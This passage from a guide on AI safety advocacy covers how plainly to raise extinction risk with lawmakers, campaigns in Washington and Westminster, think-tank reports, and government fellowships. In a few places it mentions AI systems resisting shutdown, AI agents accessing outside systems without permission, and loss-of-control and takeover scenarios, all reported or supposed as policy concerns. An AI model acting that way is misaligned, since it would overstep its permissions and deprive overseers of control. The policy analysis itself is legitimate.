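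Green-Lowe replies that a partial measure is better than no progress towards an ideal one. When his group raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, it got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. Staff were more receptive to compulsory audits, and invited the group to return and suggest edits to bills. That experience dated quickly. In 2025 he placed any binding duty on developers at the edge of what Congress would consider, but by December 2026 there were three bills that would have let the government block a model. A writer who had aimed for the middle of what Congress would consider in 2025 would have asked for too little.

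His other argument has held up better. A government that wanted to halt advanced AI development would need to know who owns the chips and data centres, and have experts to interpret that information. Building this capacity from nothing could take several months. His group's model bill would have begun that work alongside the audits, which could have made a later halt easier. A weak law that overrides state rules and gives the government no new information would make a halt harder. The official should therefore check what powers and knowledge each option would leave the government with, because equally modest measures can differ greatly in this.

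An official can also decide what an adequate measure would have to achieve before writing the options, and admit it if none of them is enough. On the worked page, that might take three more sentences:

> None of these options would control developers abroad, and a 60-day test could miss a well-hidden fault. Option 3 is only a first step towards protection against either. We can advise separately on an international agreement.

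## Deciding how plainly to speak of extinction

The worked page on the SAFE AI Act doesn't mention extinction. A House member could agree with all of it and never learn that some people want a waiting period because they think AI might kill everyone. AI safety advocates would disagree about whether the omission is tactful or cowardly.

### The case for saying it outright

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the word "cowardly" in MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He was criticizing what people say rather than how they say it, and he accepts that arrogance puts listeners off. But he thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of worrying about extinction makes the worry look shameful, even though Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have expressed it in public.

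He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, fearing that superintelligence would wipe out humanity and thinking it could start within three years.

Soares also thinks a mild proposal can make a grave warning harder to believe. He advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. As he describes it, the bill more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. He thinks a politician who hears both the warning and this request may suspect a hidden motive, because people who really expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than an annual report.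 He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about regulation as a threat to competition, as if AI were an ordinary industry.

One of the drafters instead concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. MIRI's essay concedes that the veto fits both explanations. Soares's newer evidence was the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

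That's a good result for a book with that title, but praising a book doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. Soares was also asking readers to pre-order it. The SB 1047 drafter found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that although plain speech worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

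### The case for starting with nearer harms

An advocate can instead begin with harms that are already happening or look close, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy partly took this approach with Congress. It was open about its concern with catastrophe but also held panels on AI and music, education or national security, to meet staff it wouldn't otherwise have met. Green-Lowe found that looking closely at almost any use of AI led people to some of the more threatening risks. He wanted Congress to already know his proposals and take them seriously by the time a disaster or public pressure made it act.

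There is usually better evidence for nearer harms than for extinction, and they sometimes justify the same measures. For example, testers need much the same access to a model to check whether it can help with a cyberattack as to check whether it would resist shutdown. An official who cites cyberattacks to argue for that access can persuade a colleague who thinks the idea of extinction is absurd, and the testers can then test for both behaviours.

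Some critics think the nearer harms are the main problem. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and military AI, while technology executives get very rich. A brief that opens with extinction will probably lose a reader who agrees with her, and one that mentions present harms only to get the reader's attention might too.

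This approach risks leading a government to deal only with the harm it has heard about. In December 2024, four senators turned a two-page framework into a bill about the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Green-Lowe points out that the bill did nothing about AI systems whose goals conflict with those of people. An advocate worried about such systems could have helped pass the whole bill without making any progress on that concern.

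An advocate can honestly leave extinction out of a brief if the recommendation is sound without it. But suppose an advocate wants a 60-day wait because of the risk of extinction and argues for it only as a way to prevent fraud. If preventing fraud would not justify the $300 million cost, the advocate is misleading the reader, who may later find out and distrust the rest of the brief.

### Meetings in Washington, 2023 to 2025

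*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. He had first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority of them had never talked to congressional staff, and one prominent person told him not to go.

Few staff dismissed extinction as science fiction, though Akash had expected them to. Many seemed worried but had no plans to work on it and were glad somebody else was. In about one office in ten, he heard that the member was very interested and might introduce or help shape a bill. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. Many people asked to see a draft bill, which he didn't have.

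These meetings weren't much of a test of plain speech. Akash told staff that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, and usually mentioned loss of control only as one item in a longer list. He said he would probably emphasise it more next time. He also warned that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them they have wasted an hour. A commenter who had done AI policy work in Washington wrote that many staffers are hired for their skill at pretending to listen, and that the easiest members to reach have the least power.

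The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 and had held 406 congressional meetings by the time it appealed for money in 2025. Its staff explained catastrophic risk to people who had often never heard of it, and many listened. The center was also open about catastrophe when it argued for audits, so the blank stares it got when it raised a ban seem to have been a response to the request more than to the danger. But Green-Lowe gives only a general impression and doesn't say how often his team raised a ban, and he was defending his choice to ask for less.

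Asking for less had mixed results. Three offices accepted the Center for AI Policy's edits to their bills, but none of the bills passed. Congress also produced two long reports on AI in this period. According to Green-Lowe, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed the risk as lacking rigorous evidence. The center has since run out of money and stopped most of its work.

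### ControlAI in Westminster

When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to some staffers and MPs, they all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, and she almost believed them.

They were wrong. By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the statement. By February 2026, she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. She now asks how many people advice comes from before she acts on it, and she demands much more evidence before changing a message she thinks is central.

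The statement is more careful than the warning about it suggests, and an MP who thinks extinction unlikely could sign all of it. It opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called for action on the risk of extinction, which is true whether or not they are right about the risk. It then praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine. The only danger signatories assert themselves is that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They then ask for the binding regulation the government had already promised.

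ControlAI was blunt about the danger from the start and expanded its request gradually. It wanted more than regulation but left that out of the statement. García Martínez reports that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, her team could concentrate on the case for prohibiting superintelligence. MPs called for a prohibition in debates and articles in December 2025. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium, and asked ministers whether they would consider a ban.

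On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Emergencies include large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life, so an attack on the power grid would qualify as well as an extinction threat. Ministers would also have to report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. By early May, the Commons hadn't considered the amendment.

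In the United States, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and it openly asks for a global prohibition. This is a closer test of Green-Lowe's experience than anything in Westminster, although the group publishes the number of briefings but not how many people agreed.

### What the signatures show

lgonza and a co-author published the fullest assessment of the British campaign on the EA Forum in 2026. It isn't independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

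ControlAI had a reported 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on Parliament. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza compares this with eight other British campaigns and ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed of recruitment.

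The ranking depends on which lawmakers you count. The table below uses the assessment's figures for campaigns that sought MPs' support and reported a clear total. It excludes peers and members of the devolved legislatures.

| Campaign | MPs who gave support | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (AI regulation) | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
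| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI recruited lawmakers overall about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but recruited MPs at the same rate. The other campaigns had advantages. Most people already supported an EU referendum, for example, and the Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which are easy for an MP to give. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, also had a far larger staff. ControlAI started with no contacts and a subject few MPs had thought about, so matching Zero Hour's rate among MPs is still impressive.

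None of this shows whether the word "extinction" helped. The other campaigns were all about different subjects, and nobody asked a similar group of MPs to sign a milder statement about AI. Perhaps 60% would have signed one, or perhaps only 20%, because it would have sounded less urgent. ControlAI could find out by choosing at random which version each parliamentarian sees. If the share who signed differed by 20 percentage points, say 50% against 30%, ControlAI would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means 180 briefings, more than García Martínez had given by February. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 770, more than there are MPs. Testing two versions of the invitation email would take less work.

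The people in the meetings had also chosen to be there. ControlAI sent its invitations widely, but someone who thinks extinction from AI is ridiculous is less likely to agree to a 45-minute meeting with an organisation of that name. The conversion rate therefore can't predict how a minister or official would react to an unrequested mention of extinction in a submission.

By the time of the assessment, about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting, up from one in three. Better explanations may have helped, but so may the growing list of names. Even if every meeting had been a first briefing with one parliamentarian, that rate would account for only about 80 of the 125 supporters. The others presumably signed by email or before their meeting began, perhaps because colleagues had already signed. Early supporters took a bigger risk, so their decisions are the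 best evidence of whether the wording was a deterrent.

Signing the statement is also much easier than deciding policy, because a backbencher who signs doesn't have to find the money for a regulator or explain to a company why it must wait. lgonza found at least 530 documented meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office, but its evidence is almost entirely about lawmakers, and the people who write and approve submissions might respond quite differently.

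Still, the campaign got 125 people to sign after advisers who knew Parliament had predicted that no one would. Instinct alone is no longer a good enough reason to claim that politicians will never put their names to a warning of extinction.

### Washington in autumn 2026

Some members of Congress were already worrying about the end of humanity in the spring of 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April that began with praise for automated factories and moved on to chatbots, fake pornography and the war with Iran. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, then asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". The founder of a technology think tank said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he did think the government should seriously fund safety research.

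Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. On 8 September, he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Their proposals included a compulsory kill switch, a select committee, and a ban on superintelligence, which had met blank stares a year or two earlier.

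Coxon had made a claim about what his colleagues believed, and they could confirm it within hours. García Martínez opens with the experts' statement, which works the same way.

The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Advocates of a gradual approach fear this reaction. Yet someone who isn't convinced by an extreme prediction can still agree to a modest request. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject.

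The alarm didn't produce a law that month. The House had four working days left before the election, and Republican leaders showed no sign of treating AI as urgent. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found members far from agreement. Two weeks later, after a weekend of headlines about AI agents accessing outside systems without permission, technology executives visited Washington again. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected officials to celebrate them rather than discuss strict rules. The warnings had put extinction on the agenda, but members could discuss it for weeks without agreeing on a measure.

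Researchers and politicians may also understand the same number differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had said before take-off that the company's next aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Anyone who uses the figure in a meeting should therefore explain what they want the listener to conclude from it.

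By late October, lawmakers and White House advisers interviewed for *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) said that AI company leaders had become a political liability, in part by continuing to talk about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Dario Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

The complaints were about chief executives, and many had little to do with extinction, so they don't prove that plain speech failed. Lawmakers disliked hearing about prosperity and doom from the same person, sometimes in one appearance. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, didn't trust billionaires to keep people safe, and Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the industry was bad at selling AI's benefits. Administration officials were angry that Amodei had attended a gathering with President Trump in September without mentioning safety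 incidents that had affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the White House once it had finished its reviews.

A campaigner with nothing to sell would avoid most of these complaints, and so would an official. But some members may now be tired of the subject, whoever raises it. An advocate who asks for a meeting in January should expect the first question to be about Amodei.

### Choosing the words for a particular brief

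It helps to start with the request. Fraud and cyberattacks couldn't justify the cost of a treaty to halt advanced AI development, so the brief has to say that some experts fear extinction, and say it early. For outside testing, the nearer harms are reason enough and can come first:

> Outside testers could find faults that would help criminals attack banks and hospitals. We would recommend the consultation for that reason alone. Some leading AI scientists also fear that a future system could escape human control and cause human extinction, and the same testers would look for early signs of that.

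A sceptical minister can see from the second sentence that they don't have to accept the third. Including the third lets the minister learn about the larger worry from officials, so they won't be surprised when a journalist asks about it. If space is very short, the official can move the third sentence to the meeting notes, because the recommendation doesn't depend on it.

A backbencher can be easier to speak to plainly than a minister, because a question in Parliament commits nobody to spending money. But individuals differ a great deal. The official at Soares's dinner was already more worried than the guests, while the senior Democrat on the committee would have stopped listening. García Martínez found party a poor guide to how a meeting would go. A background in computer science, work on a related law or a child in the technology industry was a better guide. An advocate who begins by asking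 what the lawmaker already thinks about AI can usually find out within five minutes how plainly to speak.

Speakers also differ in what they can credibly say. Coxon could speak from inside a leading company and had given up money to do it. García Martínez relies on the standing of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement. A career official shouldn't offer a personal view on whether humanity will survive, but can report that eminent scientists are worried and that others disagree, and tell the minister where to read both views. A chief executive who warns of extinction while selling the technology will have to explain why the company is still building it.

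Advocates can change the order and emphasis for each reader, but they should keep the claims the same. García Martínez gives every party the same message because she thinks people soon notice if it changes. Advocates can check their consistency before a meeting by imagining that the minister has read their last forum post. If they put the chance of extinction at 30% in the post but mention only fraud in the brief, they should have an honest explanation ready, such as "I'm more worried than most people, but you don't need to agree with me to support this."

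## Think tanks that write in the official form

A think tank publishes the same report for lawmakers, officials, journalists and opponents, whereas an advocate can choose different words for each lawmaker. Since 2019, money and people from the AI safety community have gone into several organisations that publish this way. Their reports are much longer than a submission, but they look enough like other government reading for an official to cite them.

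### What they publish

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for American intelligence and thought demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. CSET later announced another $42 million from the same funder, which brought CSET's funding over five years to more than $100 million.

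Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, told 80,000 Hours that advocacy is not the think tank's main purpose. CSET employs data scientists and its own translators. For one study, they analysed almost 3,000 Chinese military contract notices and found AI suppliers that had never been part of the traditional defence industry, including universities and small companies. Few officials could find this out themselves, which gives even those with no interest in superintelligence a reason to read CSET.

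CSET has also taken up a subject from the forums. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about AI that speeds up AI research. It has 27 pages before the endnotes, with five numbered findings at the front. Forum users call the extreme case an "intelligence explosion", a phrase the computer scientist I. J. Good used in 1964. In their first finding, Toner and colleagues call it a possible "major strategic surprise", defence officials' term for an unexpected attack or breakthrough. They write that experts disagree about how likely it is, but that governments should prepare now. Their introduction mentions extinction only in a quotation from other experts.

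This wording keeps much of the forum argument. Companies could automate their research in secret, and outsiders might notice only when the resulting systems began to act in the world, so "surprise" is a fair description. Toner and colleagues also keep the two main reasons for concern, that people would oversee less of the research and have less time to react to it. They explain that new data may not settle the argument because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how research works.

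The summary doesn't show how worried any of its authors are. One of them, Thomas Larsen, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, in which AI kills almost everyone in one ending. Another, Peter Wildeford, co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that grew out of an effective altruist research group.

Matheny became president of RAND in 2022. RAND began in the 1940s as a research project for the American military, long before the AI safety community existed. Its 73-page *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological weapons or geoengineering. It concludes that each route is at least possible, but that AI would have to overcome major obstacles. Sherman Kent might have approved of "possible", but he wanted the word to prompt contingency plans, and the report mostly recommends more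 research.

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the government on extreme risks. Its 2024 report on AI incidents recommended that the government log AI failures in public services, which a minister could accept without having a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. The report compared this logging to how Britain investigates air accidents.

Other organisations borrow a method their readers already use. In the method known as indications and warning, intelligence analysts list the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this to AI systems that their operators can no longer restrain. An official who has used the method to track troop movements will know what to do with the result. The method also resembles Molly Hickman's advice to forecast the events that would come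 before a catastrophe.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, took a similar approach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers policymakers "actionable tools" for "preparedness". Its summary mentions early on that California's SB 53 and a Senate bill deal with loss of control, so an official can see why the subject has come up now.

MIRI's technical governance team has kept the most of its original message. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team prefers building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and then halting development. Its best-known product is a draft agreement to do this.

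Once a think tank has published an argument in this form, more established organisations can use it. In July 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, responded to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. CNAS (2026) quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who also co-wrote the CSET report, on why companies can keep quiet about incidents that harm nobody outside the company, and then gave policymakers four priorities. This gave officials who couldn't cite Greenblatt's forum posts a source they could use.

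### One proposal in two styles

MIRI's draft agreement is useful for comparing styles because the same team has written it up several times. The formal version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a report of over fifty pages. Barnett, Scher and colleagues (2025) announced it on LessWrong on 18 November, and the team published an informal post, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the following May.

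| | The two posts | The report's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The summary calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | "Many experts argue" that premature development poses catastrophic risks |
| Vocabulary | "TLDR"; "anyone, anywhere" | "Premature development"; "multifaceted verification" |
| Numbers | No figure, but "most likely" | No probability; limits on the computation used to train AI |
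| Sources | The announcement cites the book by Yudkowsky and Soares | Unnamed experts |
| Request | An international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence | The same |

The largest change is in who makes the claim. MIRI states in the summary that catastrophe is the most likely result, while Scher and colleagues attribute the warning in the abstract to "many experts", some of whom might put the chance at 5%. Officials are used to this wording and can repeat it safely, but they can no longer tell from it how likely Scher and colleagues think a catastrophe is.

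"Premature" makes the proposal sound milder because it implies that there will be a right time. The agreement does allow for one, since it would last until development could go ahead without these risks, but a reader who knew only the word "premature" might expect a delay of a year or two.

The numbers in the formal version are limits that inspectors could check, which makes them more useful to a government than a credence, though not necessarily better founded. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes its own figures as best guesses, left in partly to make the text feel more concrete. An official who uses one of these figures in a brief should include that caveat.

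The rewritten version keeps the request and something like an epistemic status. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they accept that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

Fifty pages is still far too long for a minister. Scher and colleagues also published a 16-page conference paper in July 2026, and there is a one-page version, which is best suited to a meeting.

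Outsiders writing a brief can change an argument more, because they don't have to defend it. In a July 2026 letter, over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) split the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace it would be a good response. They assessed the argument and made 23 recommendations.

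Separating the claims lets a reader agree about the danger but reject the remedy, which someone deciding whether to sign a letter can't do. The brief calls its recommendations "low-regret", meaning they should be worth adopting even if the forecast is wrong. Some of them also name who should act. For instance, the think tank that published the brief, IFP, wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on ways to verify an agreement. But 23 recommendations are too many for a submission, so an official would have to choose the few that one minister can carry out.

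### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025, Green-Lowe argued in his fundraising series for the Center for AI Policy that the AI safety community was producing too many papers. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He sorted people mainly by their job titles on websites and LinkedIn. Some researchers also talk to politicians, but he calculated that allowing for this would still leave almost three researchers per advocate.

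He thinks the ratio is backwards. He compares the field to a building site, where one surveyor can help a thousand builders, but a crew of two can't spare anyone to survey full-time. In his account, legislators and regulators are the builders, advocates persuade them, and people who draft bills help the advocates. He places most research further from the building than any of these. He put RAND's extinction paper in the most distant group because it didn't recommend anything that a particular official could do.

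Green-Lowe's count is rough. He left out the ten people at his own organisation because they were about to lose their jobs, and including them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also didn't publish the list of names, so most readers can't check how he classified people, though he offered to consider showing it to those with a good reason to see it. The figure has circulated widely. The head of the French think tank CeSIA repeats it in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay. García Martínez repeats it too, though she doesn't think the exact ratio matters much. Neither made a new count, so both rely on Green-Lowe's estimate.

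Green-Lowe also proposes that the value of the community's policy work equals the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If quality is proportional to the number of researchers, and power to the number of advocates, this value is highest when the two groups are the same size. Moving about 73 people from research to advocacy would then raise it by almost half, but moving any more would reduce that gain. So the formula supports hiring more advocates, but not his claim that they should outnumber researchers. He could answer that more advocates are needed because politicians soon forget a meeting, whereas a good paper remains useful for years.

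The main reply to his argument is that a harmful proposal has negative quality, so more powerful advocacy makes the result worse. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research for AI governance, warns that some rules could favour large companies by keeping small ones out of the market. It calls for targeted research to make current proposals work. Others fear that a government that acts early will commit to the wrong kind of regulation and find it hard to change.

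Green-Lowe doubts that a company able to spend a billion dollars training a model would leave the market over a million-dollar audit. He estimates that his group's policies would cost the government about $60 million a year and the whole industry about $1 billion. He weighs these costs against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million.

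The reply about audits is convincing. The $1 trillion argument is less convincing because it depends on the law reducing the danger, which his critics dispute. In 2025 he could also say that almost any rule would be better than none, but that is harder to argue now that a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones.

Waiting for better research also has a drawback, because legislation is slow. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a later post in the same series, estimates that even a very popular bill introduced in May 2025 might not have produced working regulations until October 2027. In response to the fear of provoking opponents, the post argues that companies will oppose a serious bill whenever it appears. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, although most of them would have had other work to do.

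Drafting lets researchers find some of the faults in a proposal before a government adopts it. When the Center for AI Policy wrote its model bill, people kept asking which department would run the new regulator, so staff had to study how the departments were organised. NIST, the government's standards agency, told them that it didn't regulate companies and didn't want to start, which they would have been unlikely to learn from an academic paper.

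### When the reason changes

Some rewriting changes the argument as well as the style. A worry about losing control of AI is easily recast as a worry about China, because American politicians already agree that competition with China matters. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, promotes a strategy based on deterrence, nonproliferation and competition, and one of its endorsements mentions ensuring "U.S. leadership". The strategy still discusses how hard it will be to control autonomous systems, but a busy reader may remember only the call for American leadership.

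The two worries can lead to opposite policies. If the danger is that China builds superintelligence first, the United States should hurry. If nobody can control superintelligence, an American system is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and hurrying makes things worse. A compulsory 60-day wait between models would be a handicap in the first case but a precaution in the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, an interview, distinguishes the two worries by describing loss of control as a threat "regardless of which nation develops it".

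Toner's account of export controls shows how people in Washington could support a measure against China without agreeing on its purpose. In 2019, CSET's researchers identified which machines for making advanced chips only one or a few companies could supply. Restricting those machines would keep China dependent on American chips. The US government went on to restrict sales of the chips themselves. Toner told 80,000 Hours that "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on.

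Supporters first said that the chip controls would stop military uses and human rights abuses, although drones and facial recognition don't need huge data centres. They later said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI. Then David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defined winning against China as having a larger share of the chip market, which turned the rivalry into a reason to sell China chips. Toner doesn't describe CSET's work as a disguised warning about loss of control, but if someone had promoted a measure that way, its justification could be reversed in the same way.

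Security language doesn't have to do this. Abecassis and the rest of MIRI's team also present their agreement as a defensive military coalition, citing former enemies who joined forces against an urgent shared threat. In this version, China is a potential ally against the threat of superintelligence, and the request is still to halt.

A writer can also leave out the reason. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI. The submission referred several times to unacceptable risks but didn't name any, not even cyberattacks. The drafters hoped to start a discussion with officials, and feared that those who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own submission, which named the risks.

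CeSIA's head reports that staff at some think tanks talk freely with him about existential risk, but that almost all of those think tanks obscure it in public. He admits that CeSIA has done this too, and regrets taking the page about risks off its website. His evidence includes a search of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation. The word "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. But the search counted only exact words, and a reader who looked for the idea of losing control found it in about 7% of the submissions.

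His best argument is that a recommendation is easily abandoned when nobody knows the reason for it. Suppose a government brings in outside testers because a think tank called this good practice. Two years later, a company complains about the cost, nobody in the department can explain what the testers were looking for, and the minister lets the company test itself.

Green-Lowe thinks hiding the reason doesn't even help a think tank's reputation. If it passes for an ordinary security institute, politicians won't think of calling it in an AI emergency, and if they see through it, they won't trust it. CSET is a partial counterexample, since Toner often meets people who respect its work on AI and know nothing else about her. But CSET's translators and data would be worth having in any case, while an organisation that has only an argument to offer isn't useful if it hides it.

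### Telling translation from dilution

One test is whether the original author would still accept the conclusion. The Center for AI Policy's model bill meets that test. In April 2025 Green-Lowe rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to government. The government could still block a model if it wasn't satisfied with the audit, so the bill kept the measure he cared most about.

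For MIRI's agreement, a note to a British technology secretary might read:

> We recommend that you ask the Foreign Secretary to raise with the United States and China an agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Some experts think such a system could escape human control and cause human extinction, whichever country built it, though others think this very unlikely. Under the agreement, countries would limit the computing power used to train AI and inspect each other's chips. Talks would cost little and commit you to nothing, but they would not reduce the danger until countries agreed to stop.

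MIRI's researchers would probably find this timid, and would object that it gives no hint of how likely they think a catastrophe is. They could still accept it, because it asks for their agreement and gives their reason. They couldn't accept this:

> We recommend that you work with allies to stay ahead of China in AI, so that democracies build superintelligence first and set the rules for it.

The second note also concerns superintelligence and international cooperation, and it might get a better reception. But it recommends building superintelligence, and MIRI expects a catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods.

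Smaller steps are harder to judge. The annotations to the draft treaty advise against measures that only keep open the option of stopping AI research later, on the grounds that the situation is too urgent. MIRI's team is drafting such measures anyway, in case governments want them. An official should therefore ask an author whether they recommend a measure and, if not, whether they think it is still worth doing. If they don't recommend it but think it is worth doing, the brief can use the idea but shouldn't present it as the author's recommendation.

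The official should also check the reason for the brief's recommendation by imagining that the facts have changed. If China signed a reliable agreement tomorrow, someone worried about loss of control would still support outside testing at home. If the brief's reasoning would no longer support it, the brief rests on a different argument from the original, one that happened to lead to the same recommendation this year.

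Officials don't have to agree with the people whose arguments they use. An official who thinks MIRI exaggerates the danger can recommend incident reporting and nothing more. In the brief, the official should then present that recommendation as the department's own judgement and tell the minister that MIRI wanted a halt.

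## Fellowships and staff placements in government

Think tank researchers can write in a form that officials will read, but they seldom know what a minister or senator asked for that morning, whereas someone who works in the same building often does. Some AI safety funders therefore pay for people to work in government as well as for papers.

Suppose a Senate office is considering a bill on outside testing of AI models. On Tuesday afternoon, the staff learn that amendments are due by noon on Thursday. The senator already wants outside testing but dislikes creating new agencies. A researcher outside the office who has written 40 good pages on the subject may send a summary on Friday, most of it about why testing matters. An adviser in the office can write one page on Wednesday about which existing agency could license the testers.

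Policymakers are most likely to use research that is timely, relevant, brief and suitably worded, and that they can discuss with someone, according to Scott, Collier and colleagues in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*. An in-house adviser can meet all of these conditions more easily than an outside author.

Congress also has few technical staff of its own. Travis Moore, who founded the fellowship programme TechCongress, described the problem in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). As a congressional aide facing a difficult vote, he needed to know what it would mean for companies or the Department of Homeland Security to anonymise data. He couldn't find anyone in Congress to explain it, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. He estimated that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a technical background. His programme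 supplies such people, so he has a reason to emphasise the shortage, but his story shows how an office without a fellow may take its advice from a company.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. The recommendation argues that better expertise protects against too much regulation as well as too little. A politician who opposes AI regulation can therefore also want technical staff, which makes placements easier to defend than a campaign for a particular law.

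### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington nonprofit that finds placements for experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had earlier helped launch the think tank CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting people at CSET who understood the technology but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon's fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, after which Horizon became a separate organisation.

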